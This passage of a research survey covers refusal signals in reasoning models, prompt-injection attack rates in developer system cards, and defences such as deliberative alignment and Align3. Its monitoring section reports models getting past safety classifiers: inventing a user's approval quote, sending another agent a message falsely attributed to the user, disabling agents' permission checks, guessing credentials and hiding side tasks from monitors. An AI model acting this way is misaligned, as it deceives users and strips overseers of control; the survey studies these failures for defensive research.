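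The claim about intention has weaker support because of how Yin and colleagues trained the probe. They took its examples of refusals from a collection of harmful prompts and its examples of normal answers from ordinary conversations. Through most of a trace, the probe may therefore detect only that the subject is harmful. At the end, just before the model begins its answer, it may instead detect whether the model is about to refuse or comply. If so, a model that recognised harm but was never going to refuse would show the same cliff.

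In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. While the models read harmful prompts, the refusal signals in each pair were partly similar. At the first generated token, the chat model's signal stayed strong while the reasoning model's fell, though the size of the gap varied greatly between pairs.

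The distilled models nearly always opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. When the researchers replaced the opening with a single safety-related word, harmful answers fell from 49 to 20 percent in one model and from 37 to 4 percent in another. Longer reminders of up to eight tokens were mostly no better. This is direct evidence that the start of a trace can change the outcome, at least in distilled models, and it is consistent with the strong effect of opening sentences in the same model family.

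Longer reasoning traces may also weaken the refusal signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that this signal weakened in Qwen3-14B as traces grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, while the signal for harmless requests hardly changed.

### Recovery from altered traces

On other tasks, models readily change course partway through a trace, so their early decisions about refusal need a separate explanation. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They altered each trace at one of five points, from 10 to 90 percent of its length, and had the same model continue from there eight times. They used seven kinds of alteration, including a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia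 and the opening of an unrelated line of thought.

The models mostly recovered, reaching the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early alterations did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better. Recovery depended most on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered on 97 percent of problems when it continued altered traces begun by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model recovered on only 67 percent when it took over from QwQ-32B.

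Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". About 15 percent of sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt, and the share jumped after most alterations before returning to normal within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" by hand helped most after an unrelated line of thought, where it raised the recovery rate by up to 20 percentage points on average. (Forcing "Wait" on a model again and again, with no error to find, had lowered accuracy in the previous section.)

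Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it preserved the meaning. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style, usually more briefly and less accurately. Systems that continue from a summary of a long trace might also lose these signs of doubt.

Recovery also uses computation. A stray Wikipedia paragraph lengthened every model's traces by more than 50 percent on average, and the smallest model's by more than 600 percent.

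None of these tests involved refusal, and a model can check its work more easily on a problem with a definite answer than on a borderline request. Still, the results make it unlikely that models decide early whether to refuse or comply because they are unable to revise a trace. More probably, training gave them plenty of practice at correcting mathematics and little at reconsidering a refusal.

### Reconciling early and late decisions

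The early and late findings conflict less than they appear to, because a first-token probe gets almost all its information from the prompt. The opening word is nearly always the same, so two traces from one prompt get almost the same probe score even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. Ri and colleagues' most accurate probe was right about 88 percent of the time. If refusals and compliant answers are equally common, a perfect probe of this kind would reach that accuracy if 76 percent of prompts always led to the same outcome and the other 24 percent led to either outcome at random, depending on the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their 32 prompts for each model from those whose outcome varies between traces.

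The reasoning trace also seems to affect the outcome more when the model has more to weigh. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in an agent's responses to prompt injections was already fixed when the agent read them. For Qwen3-8B, turning thinking on lowered this share by 24 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The effect was largest when the injected text passed for a request from the user. When the text was openly presented as an override, 88 percent of the variation was fixed on reading even with thinking on. This is consistent with the small effect of extra reasoning on plain harmful requests.

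Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the signal represents. Recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. The self-jailbreaking models, for example, called a request illegal and then helped with it. In a small medical study, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), signs of concern appeared while the model was still reading 11 of 14 requests that it went on to refuse, but signs of refusal mostly appeared only once it began to write. The model answered six other requests that raised the same concerns. In an example from *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe halfway through the network strongly identified a prompt as harmful, yet skipping one later layer turned the refusal into compliance.

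A probe can also predict refusal from a signal that does not cause it. The prompt influences both the hidden state and the outcome, so any feature that tends to accompany refusal, such as the subject of the request, can be predictive whether or not the model uses it. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that, late in a trace, the hidden state may also contain information copied from the reasoning the model has just written.

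A probe may also pick up the words the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. One token before Qwen3.5-4B wrote its final answer, a probe identified that answer 86 percent of the time, but sixteen tokens before, it did no better than chance. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97 percent of the time, while another probe identified the eventual answer only 22 percent of the time. On multiple-choice questions, with a different model and probe, the eventual answer was easier to identify than the candidate about to be mentioned. The problem is most serious for the refusal cliff, which lies in the last tokens before the answer. It hardly affects the first-token probe, whose target usually lies hundreds of tokens ahead.

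Changing the signal is a better test of cause, though the results vary. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a model began reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Altering the corresponding signal reversed the choice in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning trace then often contained a justification for the new choice. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in reasoning models, removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance less reliably than in chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent, so the direction encoded more than refusal.

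Resampling avoids these difficulties because every continuation is text the model might have written anyway. Taking a random sample of prompts and letting models finish their thinking from successive points in each trace would show how often the later part of a trace changes the outcome. The existing studies either used prompts on which the trace was known to matter or took answers from traces that had been cut short.

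## Developers' tests and monitoring of released models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models or models without a product's filters. The best evidence about the systems people use comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's cards are especially useful because they report how often prompt injections succeed after one attempt and after many, with the model's reasoning, or "extended thinking", on and off.

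### Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade refines its injections over up to 200 attempts at each goal. It did best in the test where the models operated a computer through its screen. The 200-attempt columns show the share of goals that Shade achieved at least once.

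| Model | Thinking | One attempt | 200 attempts | One attempt, with safeguards | 200 attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | On | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Off | 20.0% | 85.7% | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | On | 28.0% | 78.6% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | Off | 35.4% | 85.7% | 18.8% | 71.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | On | 41.8% | 92.9% | 25.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 19.0% | 92.9% | 12.8% | 71.4% |

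Every figure for 200 attempts is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals, the number Anthropic gives in later system cards. If so, the attacker achieved 11 goals against Opus 4.6 with thinking and 12 without it. A difference of one goal is no evidence that thinking helped. A result of 11 out of 14 is compatible with a true success rate of about 52 to 92 percent on a larger set of similar goals.

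The goals also differed greatly in difficulty. If every attempt on every goal had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the probability that all 200 attempts on a given goal would fail would be about 10^(−17), yet this happened with three goals. If attempts are independent, a goal that is still not achieved after 200 attempts probably has a success rate below 1.5 percent per attempt, so the other 11 must have averaged about 22 percent. As with repeated harmful requests, the average success rate for one attempt is a poor predictor of how many goals will remain unachieved after many attempts.

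The safeguards are classifiers that look for injected instructions and alert the model. With thinking on, they nearly halved the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.6, but the attacker could keep trying and still achieved eight goals, compared with 11 without them.

For Sonnet 4.5, thinking more than doubled the success rate of single attack attempts, from 19.0 to 41.8 percent, though the attacker achieved 13 goals either way. In coding tasks, thinking instead lowered that rate from 31.6 to 18.3 percent, and the number of goals achieved fell from 35 to 28 out of 40. Perhaps thinking made Sonnet 4.5 better at carrying out tasks on a screen, including the attacker's, but the published figures are not enough to test this.

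The attacker's strength also mattered. Without thinking, an earlier version of Shade had achieved four of the 14 computer-use goals against Opus 4.5 and one against Opus 4.6. When the models used thinking, it achieved none against either. Anthropic then adopted the stronger attacker shown in the table. With that attacker, thinking reduced the number of goals achieved against Opus 4.5 by only one, instead of four. For Opus 4.6, thinking made a difference of one goal with either attacker.

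Thinking had no consistent effect in the remaining tests of Opus 4.6. Shade never succeeded in coding tasks, with or without thinking. In web browsing, a different attacker had ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios and succeeded in eight when the model used thinking and 11 when it did not. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 19 tool-use scenarios, thinking raised the attacker's chance of success within 100 attempts from 14.8 to 21.7 percent, although it had lowered the rate for earlier Claude models. Anthropic was still investigating why, but could do only so much because it could not see the scenarios or the model's responses.

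### Thinking in newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives corrected computer-use results for Claude Opus 5, in which Shade succeeded in 0.18 percent of attempts with thinking and 3.57 percent without. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, had reported 0.54 percent with thinking and 0.39 percent without, which seemed to show that thinking no longer mattered. Gray Swan later found that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default setting had changed for the newest models and the testers had not explicitly switched thinking off.

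The next table combines the corrected results with those for Opus 4.8, which the error did not affect, and with the July browser tests. It gives the share of successful attempts and then the number of scenarios with at least one success. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and the browser tests allowed ten. None of these runs used the classifiers that detect injections.

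| Test | Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 17.44%, 38 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 3.61%, 29 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.30%, 7 of 40 | 0.15%, 4 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 84.94%, 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 40.30%, 40 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 6.21%, 9 of 14 |
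| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 3.57%, 4 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 4.86%, 7 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 17.8%, 60 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 4.30%, 15 of 129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 1.01%, 7 of 129 |

In coding, thinking usually helps. It clearly protected Opus 4.8, and it halved the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5. The two Opus 5 comparisons are harder to interpret because a safety filter passed many of Opus 5's coding requests to Opus 4.8.

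In computer use, thinking seems to help the newest models, but the evidence is limited because the test has only 14 scenarios. In July, Sonnet 5 had a success rate of 2.25 percent with thinking and 6.04 percent in the mislabelled runs, which had thinking on by mistake. This gap is larger than the corrected gap between thinking on and off. It may not be pure chance, because the mislabelled runs used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. Either way, a difference of a few percentage points on this test could have causes other than whether thinking is on.

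In the browser tests, thinking made Opus 4.8 considerably less safe. The difference between 81 and 60 scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons in the table. Thinking made little difference for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Those two comparisons may have a flaw of their own, because the tests ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product where users cannot turn thinking off, according to the September card.

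All these tests compare thinking with no thinking, so they cannot show whether a long trace is safer than a short one. Opus 4.6 has four effort settings, but its prompt-injection results are not broken down by setting. Even the comparison with no thinking is becoming unavailable for the newest models, because developers who use Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API cannot turn thinking off.

### Safeguards outside the model

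In the browser tests, safeguards reduced successful attacks far more than thinking did. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, auto mode, checks incoming material for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. With thinking on, auto mode cut the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 81 of 129 to one. In September, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in ten of 110 browser scenarios without auto mode and in none with it. However, the red-teamers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could practise against auto mode itself would be a harder test.

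Safeguards did less against the stronger coding attacker. Checks on incoming material reduced its success rate against Opus 5 with thinking from 90.93 to 18.21 percent of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. At 18 percent, an attacker needs five or six attempts on average to succeed. Against Sonnet 5 without thinking, the same checks lowered the rate only from 40.30 to 37.51 percent, so thinking protected that model more than the checks did.

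One safeguard made prompt injection easier. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving a cyberattack, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, which is less capable and easier to hijack. In the coding test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77 percent of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also succeeded only through Opus 4.8, and failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

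Fable 5.1 may be less robust on its own than these zeros suggest, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. The earlier generation allows a better comparison, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In July, the original attacker succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts on Mythos 5, which answered requests itself. In September, it succeeded in 9.70 percent of attempts on Fable 5, where Opus 4.8 handled 99 percent of requests. The filter, which was meant to prevent a different kind of misuse, had made the attack more than 20 times as successful.

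The same weakness appeared in the browser tests. About 16 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1 fell back to an older model, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded roughly 12 percent of the time after a fallback and 0.9 percent otherwise. On a Gray Swan benchmark with more varied attacks, fallback made no measurable difference. To measure how thinking affects the safety of such a product, testers therefore need to record both the thinking setting and which model wrote each answer.

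### Other developers' models

Other developers have published few comparable figures. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and listed only one as publishing attack success rates by number of attempts, and only one as publishing results with safeguards on and off. It also cited an outside test by the security company Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3 percent to 78.5 percent when the attack ran over several turns of conversation. That test measured the effect of longer conversations, not of repeated attempts or longer reasoning.

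Anthropic's cards now include other developers' results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. The benchmark extends the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In July, an attacker had a 3.1 percent chance of succeeding in one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and a 20.0 percent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. If all scenarios and attacks were equally difficult, the chance within 15 attempts would have been about 38 percent. Attackers' chances of success within 15 attempts were 30.4 percent against GPT-5.6 Terra, 43.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 2.0 percent against Opus 5.

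By September, the benchmark had grown from 28 to 37 scenarios. The rate within 15 attempts was 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 and 4.8 percent for Opus 5. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 percent, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent. Both sets of figures come from a company comparing its own products with its competitors', although Gray Swan supplied the attacks. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards that would favour those models.

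All the models in these comparisons used thinking, so the benchmark shows large differences between developers but does not measure the effect of thinking.

### Ability retained after a jailbreak

An attack success rate measures how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, but the harm also depends on how capable the model remains. A jailbreak can make a model less capable, for example by burying the real request in a complicated prompt. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost 7.7 percent of its ability when jailbroken, compared with 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

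So attackers who broke both models equally often would get much more useful help from Opus 4.6. Thinking may not be what preserved its ability, since the models also differ in size and training. But the comparison suggests that developers should not count on jailbreaks to degrade the answers of their strongest models.

Passing requests to a weaker model can make sense despite the injection results. Opus 5 scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment when Opus 4.8 answered some of its requests, Anthropic found. Anthropic still considers the combined system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing serious harm.

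### Rare workarounds in use

Developers also monitor models while people use them, which matters more as models become better at recognising tests. The user cheema discusses this problem on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In 43 percent of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an examination of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

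Mythos 5.2 and its general-access version, Fable 5.2, date from November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are one underlying model with different safeguards. The same is true of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Their September card describes what monitoring found inside the company.

An automated system reviewed the model's traffic at Anthropic, including some evaluations. In fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single outputs), it found the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another case, after one agent refused to act without the user's direct order, the model started a second agent with a message falsely presented as the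 user's. Auto mode blocked the resulting action.

The model also reworded commands to get past malfunctioning security checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. In fewer than 0.001 percent, it tried to launch other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic reports that the model took these actions to complete the user's task rather than to pursue its own goals, and that monitoring found no sabotage or long-term deception.

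At a rate of 0.01 percent, a million completions would contain 100 workarounds and a billion would contain 100,000. These counts are upper limits because Anthropic published only a ceiling, but the rate in customers' traffic may differ from the rate inside the company.

A rate per completion can also make long tasks look safer than they are, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. If workarounds occurred independently in one completion out of 10,000, about 5 percent of tasks with 500 completions would contain at least one. Workarounds probably cluster in particular tasks, which would make the share smaller. Still, doubling the number of steps an agent takes can increase the number of incidents per task without changing the reported rate.

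The average also doesn't show how the model behaves in the situations that provoke workarounds. A behaviour can be very rare in monitored traffic because the situation that provokes it seldom arises, yet be almost certain when it does. During training, Anthropic noticed that some computer tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then built a test in which models faced a login screen without credentials. Every production Claude model it tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in 100 percent of runs. In about 20 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 also made more serious attempts to tamper with its environment.

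### Why monitoring cannot isolate reasoning

The monitoring figures don't include a breakdown by reasoning length or effort setting, and such a breakdown would not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. As in the experiments on natural traces, longer reasoning goes with harder tasks, which also involve more obstacles to work around, such as a blocked website or a failed permission check. Adaptive thinking makes the effects of reasoning length and task difficulty even harder to separate, because the model itself determines when to reason more.

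Comparing successive models doesn't solve the problem, because training, safeguards and instructions all change at the same time. Anthropic suspects that Fable 5.1 distorts users' intentions slightly more often than Mythos 5 when it passes work to other agents, but adds that new internal safeguards and new instructions for those agents may have caused the change. It also judges that Fable 5.1 probably circumvents restrictions less often than Mythos 5. Readers cannot confirm this from the published figures, which give the rate for both models only as below 0.01 percent.

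Longer reasoning may also change what a monitor detects. A model that writes out its excuse for breaking a rule is easier to catch than one that breaks it without comment, so more reasoning could raise the measured rate of rule-breaking while the true rate stays the same. If a model controls what it writes, the measured rate could instead be too low. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

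Another weakness of incident reports is that nobody knows how many similar incidents went unnoticed. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. A search of older records then showed that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic's own evaluations had caught neither case. The discovery illustrates the value of running many trials, but one incident cannot show whether a shorter trace would have prevented it.

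Users' comments are more suggestive, though less systematic. People who tried Opus 5 before its release said it sometimes performed worse at higher effort, and Anthropic's staff saw it repeatedly reconsider or recheck answers it had already verified. Anthropic notes that its measurements did not always confirm such impressions. These reports also concern the quality of the model's work, not its safety.

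A developer could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning effort settings to the same kinds of task and counting the workarounds per task. If a workaround occurs in one completion out of 10,000, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 235,000 independent completions at each of two settings. Completions from the same task are not independent, so the test would need more than that, but a company with millions of users should be able to collect enough.

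## Tests of methods for keeping alignment as computation grows

Anthropic puts its filters and injection checks around a finished model. Developers can also change how they train the model, how a system chooses among its answers, or what the model does while it reasons. In Ri and colleagues' tests, nine published defences mostly reduced either harmful compliance or over-refusal while increasing the other. A useful remedy has to avoid that tradeoff without making the model much less capable, and keep working when the model draws more samples or reasons for longer.

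### Training for repeated sampling

Standard alignment training improves single answers, but a system may return the best of N samples, and an attacker may keep the worst. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models for both situations. They proved that, for any fixed way of using a model's samples, ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the best model for that use if the reward is altered in the right way. The exact reward is impractical to compute for a real language model because it depends on the final model, which depends on the reward.

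Their practical version starts by calibrating the reward model. For each training prompt, they draw 100 answers from the reference model and replace an answer's score with the share of those 100 that it beats. This estimates the percentile u from the theory of best-of-N. They then transform u according to how people will use the model, and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the result. For best-of-4, the reward e^(10u) worked well, since it rises steeply near the top of the ranking. Against an attacker who keeps the worst answer, they used

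reward = −e^(−10u).

Moving an answer from the bottom of the ranking to the 10th percentile adds 0.63 to this reward, while moving it from the 50th percentile to the top adds less than 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on making the worst answers rarer.

The experiments used PaLM-2 S, an older Google model, with a larger model as judge. The harmlessness test measured how often the trained model's worst answer beat the reference model's worst answer. This win rate was up to 5 percent higher than with the best existing training method. When both models returned their best of four answers, the gain was up to 3 percent for helpfulness and up to 8 percent for summaries. The method requires 100 extra generations per training prompt but no extra computation when the model is used.

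A model's win rate can rise without its attack success rate falling, because one model's worst answer can beat another's while both are harmful. The method also does little to prevent very rare failures, because with 100 samples for calibration, the worst answer in 100 and the worst in 10,000 get almost the same percentile. If the reward model ranks a harmful answer in the middle, the transformed reward barely discourages it.

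Training for many samples could even weaken refusals if a developer chose the wrong objective. Ousherovitch and Tewari raised mathematics scores at 64 attempts by weighting each training problem by

w = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N],

where p is the probability that one attempt is right. At p = 0.5 and N = 64, the weight is practically zero, since 64 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer. A model that refuses a dangerous request half the time needs more training on it, but this objective would stop providing any. Their language-model experiments measured mathematics, so this is a warning about the formula and not an observed failure.

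### Selection that penalises unfamiliar answers

Khalaf and colleagues limit N to remedy bad selection, and Huang and colleagues' chi-squared rule limits how far selection can shift the whole distribution. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar, arguing that a reward model is least reliable on those answers.

Their method adds a small network that learns to reproduce the reward model's hidden state. It practises on answers that the reference model wrote to ordinary training prompts, so it does well on similar answers and badly on unusual ones. The system subtracts its error from the reward model's score:

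cautious score = r(y) − λ‖P(y) − T(y)‖².

Here r(y) is the original score of answer y, T(y) is the reward model's hidden state, P(y) is the small network's prediction of it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method adds about as much computation as scoring each answer again.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with N from 1 to 512. The small network was trained only on school mathematics, so its training didn't cover the other two tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

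| Task | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, best N | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed hard reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy there rose with every increase in N, but their averages fall by 1.5 points between the peak and N = 512. On the two harder tasks, the system did best when it returned the most familiar answer without using the reward model.

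Larger versions of the small network roughly halved the error in reproducing the hidden state, but final accuracy was slightly lower, apparently because they also reproduced the states of unusual answers well. The penalty may also partly detect poor formatting. In one of the published examples, the reward model's top choice was wrong and lacked the required answer format, which appeared throughout the small network's training data.

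Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety but leave testing this to future work. The result would depend on the small network's training data. A network trained only on mathematics would probably treat a refusal as unfamiliar and give it a lower score. If the training data included many refusals of harmful requests, the network might help the system choose a refusal when a jailbreak produces a mixture of answers.

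### Reasoning about written rules

Deliberative alignment aims to use a model's reasoning trace to protect it. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for the company's o-series models in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). A model first receives requests together with the relevant safety policy, and writes a trace and an answer for each. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts, keeps the examples that a grader rates well and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The paper reported more resistance to jailbreaks, less over-refusal and better generalisation to unfamiliar cases. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) used a similar method and also reported better generalisation to unfamiliar attacks.

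In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research applied the method to covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that o3's rate of covert actions over 26 evaluations fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent after the model learned to reason about a written rule against them. At a constant rate of 0.4 percent, 1,000 independent runs would still have a 98 percent chance of including at least one covert action.

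Some of the drop may not carry over to real use. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the models often recognised they were in a test, and that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions. Apollo Research therefore argues that such training should work whether or not a model believes it is in a test, and should generalise far beyond its training cases.

Smaller models can learn the style of safety reasoning and still keep unsafe behaviors. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* covers 42 pairs of models, in which a student with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from reasoning traces written by a teacher. In many cases where a student's single answer was harmful, most of eight sampled answers to the same request were safe, which suggests that better selection among samples could help.

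When the model from before this training and the trained model processed the same answer, their hidden states at the end of it were also more alike if the answer was harmful. The proposed rule draws eight answers and returns the one for which the two states are least alike. On average, it lowered attack success by 28 to 35 percent of its previous value on three collections of attacks. After further reinforcement learning, the reduction was 22 to 48 percent. The rule also lowered scores by 7.6 percent on school mathematics and 11.4 percent on general knowledge before that further training, and by slightly less after it.

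The selection rule added almost no protection against an attacker that rewrote its prompt up to eight times. For a 7-billion-parameter student, deliberative alignment alone cut attack success from 68 to 18 percent, and adding the rule left it at 18 percent. For a 1-billion-parameter student, deliberative alignment cut attack success from 88 to 68 percent, and adding the rule lowered it to 66 percent.

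Choosing the answer in which the student model was most confident, a selection rule borrowed from mathematics, raised attack success by a relative 46 to 87 percent, and by 54 to 146 percent after reinforcement learning. A developer who adds this kind of selection to improve accuracy could therefore make a model less safe without changing its weights.

### Checking the rules during reasoning

Training a model on written rules is inconvenient when each product has its own rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, instead guide the model's reasoning at inference time. Their method, Align3, first has the model reason about how to be helpful under the product's behavioural rules. When the model is about to stop thinking, it must revise its reasoning to satisfy the safety rules. It then checks its reasoning against all the rules before answering.

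The test had 1,500 prompts in five settings, such as children's stories and travel planning, with 103 rules in all. Two-thirds of the prompts invited a violation, and an existing attack tool had disguised their intent. GPT-4.1 judged whether each response broke any safety rule and what share of the relevant behavioural rules it met. Every method's prompt included the rules. The results below are for Qwen3-14B.

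| Method | Safe responses | Behavioural rules met | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 64.3% | 70.6% | 946 |
| Best of 15, no thinking | 64.2% | 75.3% | 14,231 |
| 15 rounds of revision, no thinking | 67.2% | 77.6% | 37,626 |
| Ordinary thinking | 70.0% | 73.8% | 1,550 |
| Longer thinking | 70.1% | 73.5% | 1,837 |
| Align3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 1,832 |

Longer thinking and Align3 used almost the same number of tokens, but only Align3 improved safety over ordinary thinking. For this model, the content of the extra reasoning mattered more than its length. Align3 also slightly increased the share of behavioural rules met, so the model did not become safer just by refusing more. By contrast, two models with dedicated safety training, RealSafe-R1-8B and STAIR, gave safe responses 84 and 89 percent of the time on this test but met only about 37 percent of the behavioural rules.

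Best-of-15 used 15 times as many tokens as a single answer and left safety unchanged. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that its reward model scored content more than safety. The theory of best-of-N predicts that selecting by score will not change how often a flaw appears if the flaw is unrelated to the score.

Align3 helped less on a weaker model. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of safe responses rose only from 53.7 to 58.7 percent, although the share of behavioural rules met rose from 45.4 to 57.0 percent. Even Qwen3-14B broke a safety rule in nearly a quarter of its responses. The attacker also had no chance to adapt to Align3.

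### Safety examples in the model's own words

Safety training can damage a model's reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspect that this is because another model usually writes the training examples, so the target model has to learn an unfamiliar style along with the refusals. They have the target model restate each reasoning trace and answer in its own words, then train it on the restatements. If a restatement exceeds 5,000 tokens or turns into commentary on the task, they use the original.

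They tested this on s1.1-7B, one of the models in Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking experiments. The model initially averaged 57.8 percent accuracy on four reasoning tests, and 38.3 percent of its responses to harmful requests were safe. Training on a set of short refusals raised the safe share to 99.5 percent but cut accuracy to 18.5 percent. Training on the restated examples raised the safe share to 96.3 percent and cut accuracy to 48.7 percent.

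Restating the examples recovered most of the lost ability, but unsafe responses to jailbreaks rose from 1.2 to 8.8 percent. With a second training set, restating the examples raised accuracy from 21.1 to 42.3 percent and left average safety at 98.4 percent. But on another test with a different automated judge, the same model gave harmful answers 40 percent of the time, whether it was trained on the original or the restated examples. With a third set, accuracy rose only slightly, from 40.7 to 44.1 percent.

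Unfamiliar style may only partly explain the lost accuracy. Yong and Bach mixed 50 safety examples into this model's ordinary reasoning data and saw no loss of accuracy, so training on safety examples alone may also reduce accuracy. All answers also had to fit within 5,000 tokens, so some of the loss could come from traces cut off at that limit.

The safety tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This produces one fixed answer per prompt, so the tests give no information about less likely answers. The listed tests also do not measure over-refusal, which matters because the method trains models on refusals.

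### Practice in recovering from unsafe reasoning

A model trained only on safe traces gets little practice at recovering from an unsafe one. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with reinforcement learning that starts from the model's own mistakes.

During training, a second model labels each token of the trace as safe or unsafe. If two consecutive tokens are labelled unsafe, the system stores the trace up to and including the first unsafe token. The model later has to continue from this stored beginning. It earns a reward of 1 if it ends with a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. New entries replace the oldest ones, so the stored beginnings reflect the model's current mistakes.

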